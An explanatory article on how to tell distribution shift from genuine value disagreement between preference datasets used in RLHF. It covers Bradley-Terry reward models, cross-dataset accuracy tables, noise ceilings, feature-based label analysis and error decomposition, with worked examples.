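# Telling distribution shift apart from genuine value disagreement between preference datasets

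## What a preference dataset records and why two can disagree

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a *comparison*, which is a prompt (whatever a user typed to a chatbot) with two candidate responses, and a label showing which response an annotator picked as better. Developers of AI language models use these datasets to teach a model which kinds of answers people like. A *preference model*, or reward model, is a program that learns to predict the annotators' choices.

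Different groups have built such datasets with different people, prompts and instructions, and the results often conflict. A preference model that does well on one dataset can do badly on another, occasionally worse than chance. This happened within a single project at the AI company Anthropic, where annotators produced one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model trained on either set alone scored far below chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the new comparisons would get about half of them right, so a score well below half means that the model learned a rule that systematically contradicts the new labels.

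A contradiction between two preference datasets can have several causes, and it looks much the same whichever is at work. The model may have been given text unlike anything in its training data, in which case it needs more data. Or the two groups of people may want different things, in which case more data will not help and somebody has to decide whom the system should serve.

### How developers use comparisons

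Preference data are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide into three stages. The process starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text. In the first stage, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Writing good answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct answer. So in the second stage people only compare the model's responses, and a preference model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. In the third stage, an algorithm trains the language model on further prompts to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

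For InstructGPT, an early and influential OpenAI model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts in the first stage of training, 33,000 in the second and 31,000 in the third. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explains that a contractor ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. This is common practice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) points out that the major public datasets either use one annotator per item or combine several annotators' labels into one consensus label. Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model, but they use the same data, so its contradictions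 affect them too.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for the responses, and $r(x,A)$ for the score of $A$. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,w) - r(x,l))$ over all comparisons, where $w$ is the winning response, $l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the S-shaped function in the formula above.

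The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Two preference models can therefore be compared by their predicted choices, but not by their raw scores.

A preference model in effect estimates a *preference rate*, the share of a dataset's annotators who would choose response $A$ over response $B$ under the dataset's instructions. A rate of 73% could mean that every annotator leans toward $A$ but would sometimes pick $B$, or that 73% would always pick $A$ and 27% would always pick $B$. The fitted score difference is 1 in both cases. If each comparison has only one label, the dataset contains a single draw from the rate rather than the rate itself.

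The method works well on material like its training data. Bai and colleagues checked their helpfulness model's predicted probabilities against held-out choices and found them very well calibrated, meaning that annotators picked the favoured response about as often as the model predicted. This calibration isn't guaranteed for comparisons from other sources.

### Three distributions in one dataset

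To see what "somewhere else" can mean, it helps to take a dataset apart. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, treat each entry as a draw from a product of three distributions. With $y$ for the label (1 if $A$ wins, 0 if $B$ wins), that is

$$P(x, A, B, y) = P(x) \cdot P(A, B \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid x, A, B)$$

The factors are the distribution of prompts, the distribution of response pairs given the prompt, and the distribution of labels given both. Whoever builds a dataset makes decisions about all of them. They choose who writes the prompts, which language models answer, who judges, and what the judges read before they start. Research on conflicting preferences leans on a small number of public datasets, and they differ in every factor:

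- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset from the 2022 project, in which crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and picked the more helpful reply in one half and, while trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful reply in the other.
- Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe, is a public website where volunteers type any prompt they like and vote between two unnamed models; it later took the name LMArena and had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).
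- PRISM comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, who had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models, often about contested subjects, and rate the replies with no guidelines on what makes a good one.
- Community Alignment holds 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, for which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, prompted a model to write responses that reflect diverse values.
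- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, has 166,800 preference labels on potentially harmful exchanges, many of them with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness.
- Stanford Human Preferences consists of pairs of Reddit comments, with readers' votes on the site standing in for annotators' choices.
- UltraFeedback takes its labels from ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) notes, so a conflict between UltraFeedback and a human dataset is not a conflict between two groups of people.

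The middle factor, the choice of responses, is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one. If the language model produces only secular replies, annotators never choose between the two, and the dataset holds no information about that preference. The team sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and checked them for values common in international surveys. In 60 to 80% of cases, no response in the set expressed traditional values, or none put economic and physical security first.

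According to Movva and colleagues, annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that in both datasets, the person who judged the replies had also supplied the prompt. Yet the response pairs in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the subject, while those in Community Alignment differ mostly in content. PRISM's pairs differ in this way because they come from many models answering independently. A preference model trained on one dataset therefore gets few examples of the contrasts in the other.

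Two datasets have an *input shift* when they differ in which prompts and responses appear. This is a difference in the first two factors of the factorisation, and statisticians call it covariate shift. The datasets have a *conditional shift* when their preference rates differ for the same comparison, whatever the cause. This is a difference in the last factor, and it is also called concept shift.

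Two datasets can appear to disagree about values when only their inputs differ. Suppose that in both datasets 80% of annotators would favour a refusal when a user asks how to build a bomb, and 20% would favour one when a user asks about the side effects of a medicine. Bombs are the subject of 90% of comparisons in the first dataset and 10% in the second, and the rest concern medicines. Refusals then win 74% of the time in the first dataset and 26% in the second, although the two groups would answer any given question alike. Now suppose instead that 80% of one group and 30% of the other favour a refusal on the same bomb question. No preference model can match both groups, however much data it has, because it returns one probability per comparison.

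Strictly speaking, "distribution shift" covers both of these, since a change in any factor changes the distribution of the data, but people in the field usually use the term more narrowly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists label noise, ambiguity of preference and distribution shift as separate problems, and uses the last term only for responses unlike those in a preference model's training data. Someone who asks whether two datasets show distribution shift or a difference in values is asking whether the model made a mistake on unfamiliar text or the people whose preferences it is predicting want something else.

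That contrast does not correspond exactly to the one between input shift and conditional shift. Input shift need not cause any model error, and conditional shift can have several causes besides values. Public datasets also tend to differ in many ways at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested preference models across several of them and described the shift as a combination of changes in prompts, response sources and labelling policies, so no single factor can be identified as the sole cause of the drop in accuracy.

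### Five possible causes

A contradiction between a preference model and a second dataset can come from any of five sources, alone or together.

1. The preference model is wrong about comparisons unlike those it trained on. Bai and colleagues found that theirs strongly favoured a fluent but subtly false account of US elections over an admission of ignorance. They suspect that this happened partly because a person had written the false account, whereas all the training responses came from language models. Training data from the new territory can fix this, since no two people need have disagreed about anything.
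2. The labels are unstable. The same annotator might choose differently next week, or might hold no opinion and click something anyway, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*. The remedy is to ask again and to discount answers that do not hold up; a better model would have nothing more to learn from them.
3. The instructions or the interface differed. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with each other 69.0% and 66.5% of the time, against 61.7% when they gave one overall verdict. Buttons matter as well. An Arena voter can choose "tie" or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, while the builders of HH-RLHF left out ties and the faintest preferences. Here one has to put the same question to both groups, or else stop treating the labels as answers to one question.
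4. The mix of annotators differed. Each kind of person answers as they would elsewhere, but the kinds turn up in different proportions, which produces a *composition effect*. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data; Arena had some 90,000 voters by January 2024. Reweighting both datasets to a common population removes the effect, provided that somebody recorded who the annotators were.
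5. The people have different values. Neither cleaning nor reweighting will make this go away. Developers have to choose whose preferences to follow, or try to serve several groups at once, which is the aim of work on *pluralistic alignment*.

Mistaking one cause of disagreement for another does damage in both directions. Xu and colleagues worry that developers who treat all disagreement as error erase legitimate differences between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) worry that developers who treat all disagreement as a difference in values may end up building personalised models of people's random clicks. They sort annotators' answers into non-attitudes, preferences made up on the spot, artefacts of the measurement, and genuine preferences, and they recommend pluralistic methods only for the genuine ones. Both warnings seem right, so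 developers need to find the cause of a disagreement before deciding how to handle it.

### What counts as a genuine value disagreement

*Genuine value disagreement* is a difference in preference rates that remains when the items, the instructions, and the raters' understanding and relevant factual beliefs are the same, and the judgements are stable. Each condition rules out another explanation for the difference.

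Using the same items removes input shift. It also removes the need for a preference model, because one compares people's choices with other people's choices instead of with a prediction. Understanding must be listed separately from instructions because people can read the same words differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same person twice does not reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the researchers did not mean to ask.

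People with the same aims can want different responses because they hold different factual beliefs. Suppose two annotators both want fewer overdoses. One thinks a chatbot should state the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, because people who know it will stay under it. The other thinks the figure helps people who want to harm themselves. Evidence about what readers do with the information could settle their dispute, but it couldn't if they cared about different things. To assess stability, Ghafouri and colleagues look for answers that stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes.

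The definition does not specify the mix of annotators, so a gap between two datasets can be a composition effect that arises from a value disagreement. Suppose religious and secular annotators differ in values, and one dataset has more religious annotators. Reweighting the datasets to the same mix of annotators closes the gap between them, but the two groups still disagree.

A more serious worry is that holding the instructions constant discards another set of values, the developer's. Ouyang and colleagues write of InstructGPT, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labelling instructions, ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room, and used agreement with their own labels as a hiring test. Such decisions can affect results. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, and its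 researchers suspect that this lowered the harmlessness scores of their earlier model. If a developer changes its mind about what makes a good refusal, its values have surely changed.

A language model can be right to follow a preference that annotators were instructed to express, but that preference does not show what the annotators themselves value. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement to new cases, annotators who supply independent evidence, and annotators who have some authority of their own because they represent the public. It places InstructGPT in the first category. If a company tells its annotators to favour refusals and they comply, an observer learns the company's policy and that the annotators can apply it, but not what they would have picked without the instruction. Two datasets with opposed instructions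 may well reflect a real disagreement between two developers, but an observer would need to look for it in the developers' guidelines.

Vague instructions can also make labels hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so Coyne reads HH-RLHF as evidence from the annotators. But he also warns that when instructions are underspecified, some annotators will guess at company policy while others apply community standards or their own. Nobody can then tell from a label which standard the annotator used.

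### The case of refusals

One conflict shows how hard it can be to identify the causes of a disagreement. Annotators in HH-RLHF favour responses that deflect unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena's users vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowers a response's win rate in the Arena data by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference they found there. All five causes could be at work. The HH-RLHF requests came largely from people whose task was to provoke the model, while Arena's came from anybody who visited the site, so the two datasets may contain different kinds of refusals. Across the whole HH-RLHF dataset, annotators actually mark down responses that deflect instead of answering directly. HH-RLHF workers on the harmlessness task picked the *more harmful* reply, from which the dataset's users infer a preference for the other one, whereas Arena's voters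 picked the answer they liked better. Some votes in either dataset may be careless. HH-RLHF's small paid workforce also differs from Arena's crowd of volunteers in ways that nobody has fully recorded. And Arena's voters may truly want a chatbot that does what they ask. A preference model trained on HH-RLHF can be expected to mispredict many Arena votes, but those errors alone would not show which of these causes are responsible.

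## Measuring how far two datasets disagree

Researchers usually measure conflict between preference datasets with a cross-evaluation table. They train one preference model on each dataset, test every model on held-out comparisons from every dataset, and put the accuracies in a grid. The diagonal cells show each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from its own dataset, and the other cells show its accuracy on comparisons from the other datasets.

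*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) includes such a table for HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Its models are ordinary Bradley-Terry models.

| Test set | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | **72.2%** | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Skywork | 74.0% | **92.6%** | 82.6% |
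| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 71.7% | **81.1%** |

Accuracies are easiest to compare within a row, where every cell uses the same test comparisons and labels, so differences come from the models. On HH-RLHF's test set, training on Skywork instead of HH-RLHF lowers accuracy by 10.3 percentage points, and training on UltraFeedback lowers it by 14.1. Columns are harder to interpret. The model trained on HH-RLHF scores 74.0% on Skywork's test set but 72.2% on HH-RLHF's. Skywork's labels are probably easier to predict, since a model trained on them gets 92.6% right, and the HH-RLHF model is very unlikely to have learned Skywork's preferences better than the ones it was trained on.

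A loss of about ten points can also matter more on one test set than on another. Guessing gets about 50%, so on HH-RLHF's test set the HH-RLHF model is 22.2 points above chance, and the Skywork model keeps 11.9 of those points, or 54%. On Skywork's test set, the Skywork model is 42.6 points above chance, and the UltraFeedback model keeps 32.6 of those points, or 77%. None of the nine cells falls below 50%, so no two of these datasets conflict as badly as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did.

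The table doesn't show why the losses occur, because the datasets differ in many ways at once. Matching datasets by their stated aim does not fix this. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested each model only on other datasets with the same aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Most of its models learned from labels generated by a weaker model, but much of the shortfall on unfamiliar datasets remained when models learned from the original labels.

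The training method also affects accuracy. Nikulkov trained models with an extra objective that pushes a model's score partway through a response to predict its final score. This raised the Skywork model's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 71.7% to 75.4% but lowered the UltraFeedback model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 58.1% to 56.5%. The labels did not change, so a gap of a few points may have nothing to do with the annotators.

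### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect preference model cannot get every label right if people disagree. Suppose 75% of a population prefers response $A$, and a dataset records the choice of one person from that population. A model that predicts $A$ is right 75% of the time, and no other strategy does better. For a preference rate $p$, the best possible accuracy is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The dataset's *noise ceiling* is the average of this accuracy over all comparisons.

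Two people from that population agree with each other less often than the model agrees with either of them. Both pick $A$ with probability $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, and both pick $B$ with probability $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, so they agree 62.5% of the time. If two datasets each took a label for this comparison from that same population, the labels would therefore differ 37.5% of the time, even with no underlying difference between the datasets.

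Correcting for chance does not solve the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, rescales the agreement rate so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 62.5% gives a kappa of $(0.625 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. That looks like weak agreement, even though the same people produced both sets of labels.

Most datasets have only one label per comparison, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. A batch of comparisons with two independent labels each is enough to put limits on it. Write $m = |2p - 1|$ for the margin on a comparison, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The best accuracy on that comparison is $(1+m)/2$, and two labels agree with probability $(1+m^2)/2$. Averaging over comparisons, an observed agreement rate $a$ implies

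$$a \;\le\; \text{noise ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The accuracy ceiling is at its lower limit if annotators are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and at its upper limit if they split by the same margin on every comparison. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an agreement rate of 73% among the annotators for InstructGPT. That puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%, so a model with 75% accuracy on such labels might be close to the ceiling or nine points below it.

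The same reasoning shows how to compare two groups. Let $D_{12}$ be the probability that a label from group 1 contradicts a label from group 2 on the same comparison, and let $D_{11}$ and $D_{22}$ be the probabilities that two labels from within each group contradict each other. Then

$$D_{12} - \frac{D_{11} + D_{22}}{2} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

Suppose 90% of the first group and 60% of the second prefer $A$. Labels from different groups conflict 42% of the time, while labels from two members of the second group conflict 48% of the time. The average conflict within the groups is 33%, so only the remaining 9 percentage points reflect a difference between them. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, which equals the 30-point gap between the groups.

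A cross-evaluation table would not show this gap at all. A model that had learned the first group's preferences would pick $A$ and score 60% on the second group's labels, which is the second group's ceiling. If the groups chose $A$ 55% and 45% of the time instead, the model would score 45% against a ceiling of 55%. Accuracy depends only on which response a model favours, so a small difference of opinion that crosses 50% lowers the score by ten points, while a large one on the same side of 50% has no effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing predicted probabilities as well as predicted winners.

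Another option is to remove human noise from the test. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested preference models trained on four datasets on one UltraFeedback test set, relabelled by a single reward model. Because the reward model always gives the same comparison the same label, the highest possible score rises to 100%, but the scores then measure agreement with the reward model rather than with people.

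### What simple dataset metrics can add

When a dataset has no repeated labels, simpler metrics can give a rough indication of how noisy it is. Shen and colleagues compared HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena votes on scale, label noise and information content.

The effect of scale was measured by how much accuracy improves when the training set doubles. PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. But a bigger dataset was not always better. On the safety questions of RewardBench, a public test for preference models, training on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

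The team measured sensitivity to noise by swapping the winner and the loser in 30% of the training comparisons. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 93% of its original accuracy on UltraFeedback but only 79% on HH-RLHF. As the noise increased, predicted probabilities moved toward 50% instead of reversing. Random carelessness among annotators is therefore a poor explanation when a model scores far below chance on another dataset.

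Information content is how much the two responses in a pair differ, and HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Annotators tend to agree less when responses are similar in quality. Shen and colleagues also suspect that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with, because the predictions of models trained on them moved toward 50% faster. Similar responses and noisy labels would both help explain why even the model trained on HH-RLHF itself reaches only 72.2% in Nikulkov's table.

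None of these metrics can detect a conflict. Reversing every label in a dataset would not change its size or the similarity of its responses, and would hardly change its tolerance for noise.

### Finding out what the labels reward

Somebody has to look at the responses to learn what two datasets disagree about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues automated much of this work with a three-step method.

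The team first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. People can't interpret the individual numbers in this difference, so the team trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses each difference in terms of 32 features and tries to rebuild the difference from them. On average, only four features may be active per pair, which encourages the network to use each one for a single recurring contrast. A positive value means that response $A$ shows more of the feature, and a negative value means that $B$ does.

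In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with high values on a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. If its marks do not correlate significantly with the feature's values, the team discards the feature. About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset. Neither of the first two steps uses the annotators' choices, so the remaining features describe only the options annotators had.

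The labels come in at the third step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. A positive $\beta_j$ means that annotators tended to choose responses with the feature, holding length constant. Without the length term, the coefficient of any feature common in long responses would also reflect annotators' general preference for length. Movva and colleagues convert the coefficients into changes in predicted win rate, which are easier to interpret.

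The team measured how well these features explain the labels, using a fine-tuned preference model for comparison. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random comparison that $A$ won above a random one that $A$ lost. Guessing gives 0.5, while the features averaged 0.672 and the preference model 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of the preference model's advantage over guessing, even though only four were active per pair.

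Individual datasets varied widely around the average, with 93% for Chatbot Arena and only 30% for HH-RLHF. The features listed for HH-RLHF leave out most of what a preference model can learn from it, so conclusions about its annotators are less reliable than those about Arena's voters.

Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down why they chose a response, which allowed a separate check on the method. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The method seems to find things that annotators care about, though people's explanations of their choices are not fully reliable.

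### The same features in five datasets

Each dataset gets its own autoencoder, so a feature from one has no exact counterpart in another. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues picked twelve feature descriptions general enough to apply to any of them. For 10,000 random comparisons from each of five datasets, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked which response showed each feature more. The team then ran the same length-controlled regression as before, leaving out any feature that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's comparisons.

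Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting were preferred across datasets. Other features helped in some datasets and hurt in others. A flippant joke in place of advice raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas a dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM. Reddit's readers liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators did not. In general, the datasets split into two groups, with Reddit and Arena in one and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment in the other.

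How much a reversal matters depends partly on its size and setting. When the team used features from Reddit's own autoencoder, giving a witty one-liner instead of advice added only 3 points on Reddit. Someone who upvotes a joke in a forum thread also may not want jokes from a chatbot.

The team also prepared the datasets differently. They kept only Reddit pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many votes as the loser, and used only the best and worst responses from each PRISM turn. This filtering probably makes preferences in those two datasets look stronger, but it is less likely to change their direction.

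The conflict over refusals rests on a looser comparison because it comes from the separate lists of features, not the twelve shared ones. Arena has a 31-point penalty for refusals, and the counterpart in HH-RLHF is a 14-point penalty for complying with a violent or illegal request. The two features seem to cover similar situations. When Movva and colleagues read the Arena comparisons with the highest values, they found refusals of toxic requests losing to unsafe answers. They later reversed some of those labels to train a safer model. But nobody marked the two datasets by a common standard, so the 31 and the 14 are not on the same scale.

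### A second method for the same job

An older method gives a similar result for Arena and PRISM. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of a dataset's labels as possible. A language model first reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the labels, and retains the best.

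The team then tested some of these principles on several datasets. The principle "Emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched the preferred response in 58.0% of the PRISM comparisons where it applied, but in only 40.8% of those in Chatbot Arena. It applied to 46% of PRISM's comparisons and 10% of Arena's, so the datasets differed in their inputs as well as their labels.

The principle is also less precise than it seems. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's annotators favoured neutral discussions of religion by 9 points but gave a 14-point penalty to replies that declined to give any opinion on controversial topics. Someone who read only the principle might conclude that PRISM's annotators like evasive answers.

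Movva and colleagues compared their method with the older Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method for each dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI missed Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. It did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features and four of theirs remained significant in a single regression that included both sets.

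Both methods find only correlations. A principle may predict annotators' choices even if they never considered it, and Findeis and colleagues point out that several different lists of principles might fit a dataset equally well.

MultiPref gives a sense of how much annotators differ when the inputs are the same, because experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all labelled the same comparisons. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) scored traits in this dataset from −1 to 1 by multiplying Cohen's kappa by the share of comparisons in which a trait distinguished the two responses. Across annotators, the scores for verbosity ran from 0.30 to 0.38, and those for structured formatting and formal language spread over just 0.07. The annotators' preferences on these traits differed slightly in strength but not in direction. However, MultiPref's experts and non-experts may have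 had similar values, so this does not prove that different inputs caused the reversals elsewhere.

### Unwelcome or just irrelevant?

Even within one dataset, a strong dislike of a feature can be misleading about what annotators value. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasises sustainability has a predicted win rate 34 points lower than one that does not. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that the losing replies gave environmental advice the users had not asked for. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the losing reply recommended thrift shops. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing reply recommended web hosts that run on renewable energy. The prompt for diverse values presumably led the model to offer this advice whether or not anyone needed it. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators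 describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

The method is prone to this problem because its features describe responses without their prompts. A single sustainability feature therefore covers advice about both home insulation and evening wear. If another dataset mostly contained questions about cutting household emissions, the same annotators might well reward the feature they penalised here. The two datasets would then seem to show opposite values, even though the same people had labelled both. When the team added information about the prompts, predictions barely improved on average, though they improved somewhat more for HH-RLHF.

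Irrelevance may not fully explain the dislike of sustainability content, though. Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each effect varies between annotators, and sustainability was among the features that varied most, with a mean coefficient of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about one annotator in ten favours sustainability content even in this dataset. The effect also varied significantly with annotators' politics and country. Some annotators probably mind unrequested environmental advice more than others do because of their values. We would need their choices on prompts that call for such advice to find out whether they also disagree about it when it is relevant.

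## Splitting the gap between different inputs and different labels

When a preference model makes more errors on a second dataset than on its original one, some of the extra errors may come from different comparisons and some from different labels on the same kinds of comparison. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to divide the increase between these two sources. Economists have long used the same idea. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition splits an income gap between two groups into a part that comes from the groups' characteristics and a part that remains between people with the same characteristics (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*).

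Call the model's own dataset $P$ and the second dataset $Q$. For a comparison $c$ (the prompt and both responses), let $R_P(c)$ be the model's average error against $P$'s labels and $R_Q(c)$ its average error against $Q$'s. A difference between these two numbers can only come from the labels, since the model and the comparison stay the same. But one can observe both numbers only for comparisons that turn up in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to comparisons that are common in both:

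$$s(c) \propto \frac{p(c)\,q(c)}{p(c)+q(c)}$$

Here $p(c)$ and $q(c)$ are the comparison's frequencies in the two datasets. A comparison missing from either one gets no weight. The increase in error then splits into three terms, where $E_S$ means an average over the shared distribution:

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] = \underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder mix}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]}_{\text{conditional shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

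The averages over $S$ cancel, so the terms add up to the whole increase. The harder-mix term keeps $P$'s labels and moves from $P$'s comparisons to the shared ones. It is large when $Q$ has more of the comparisons that were already hard for the model in $P$. The conditional term keeps the comparisons fixed and swaps $P$'s labels for $Q$'s. The new-input term keeps $Q$'s labels and moves from the shared comparisons to everything in $Q$, including material that $P$ rarely or never contained. The harder-mix and new-input terms both measure input shift.

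### A worked example

Suppose $P$ consists mostly of ordinary requests, with some borderline ones that might call for a refusal. $Q$ has more borderline requests and some role-play, in which the user asks the chatbot to act as a character.

| Request | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Share of $S$ | Error on $P$ | Error on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Borderline | 20% | 40% | 33% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
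| Role-play | 0% | 20% | 0% | no data | 0.50 |

The total error on $P$ is $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.220$. On $Q$ it is $0.4 \times 0.22 + 0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.428$, an increase of 0.208.

For the shared distribution, the formula gives $0.8 \times 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267$ for ordinary requests and $0.2 \times 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.133$ for borderline ones, a ratio of two to one. On that mix, the model's error is 0.233 under $P$'s labels and 0.347 under $Q$'s. After rounding, the harder-mix term is 0.013, the conditional term is 0.113 and the new-input term is 0.081. Conditional shift therefore makes up about 54% of the gap.

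That percentage is less exact than it looks, because the new-input term includes some of the error caused by different labels. Role-play adds only 0.018 of that term's 0.081, since without it $Q$ would be half ordinary and half borderline requests, with an error of 0.410. The other 0.063 arises because borderline requests are more common in $Q$ than in $S$, and the model gets 60% of them wrong under $Q$'s labels. Under $P$'s labels, the same change in the mix would have added just 0.017. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of which labels to use with each input term is somewhat arbitrary.

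The shared distribution can also be defined in other ways. One alternative uses the smaller of $p(c)$ and $q(c)$, which happens to give the same two-to-one mix here. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on the definition.

### Weights from a classifier that guesses the dataset

Nobody can look up $p(c)$ for real text, since almost every comparison occurs only once. Cai and colleagues get around this by training a classifier to guess which dataset a comparison came from. If the classifier sees equal numbers from both, the ideal probability that it can assign to $Q$ is

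$$\pi(c) = \frac{q(c)}{p(c)+q(c)}$$

Up to a constant, $\pi(c)$ is also the weight that turns a sample from $P$ into a sample from $S$. We therefore weight each comparison from $P$ by $\pi(c)$ and each comparison from $Q$ by $1-\pi(c)$, and take weighted averages of the model's errors. If the datasets differ in size, the weights need a standard correction.

In the example, $\pi$ is 1/3 for ordinary requests, 2/3 for borderline ones and 1 for role-play. The weighted error on $P$ is

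$$\frac{0.8 \times \tfrac13 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times \tfrac23 \times 0.30}{0.8 \times \tfrac13 + 0.2 \times \tfrac23} = 0.233$$

as before. Role-play gets a weight of $1-1=0$ and drops out. Comparisons whose origin is hard to guess keep the most weight within their own dataset, relative to how often they occur there.

The errors on $P$ have to come from held-out comparisons, or ordinary overfitting will look like a shift. The order of the two responses in each comparison also has to be shuffled before they go to the classifier. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* notes that most preference datasets store the winning and losing responses in separate fields. Feeding the fields to the classifier in that order gives it the label along with the input.

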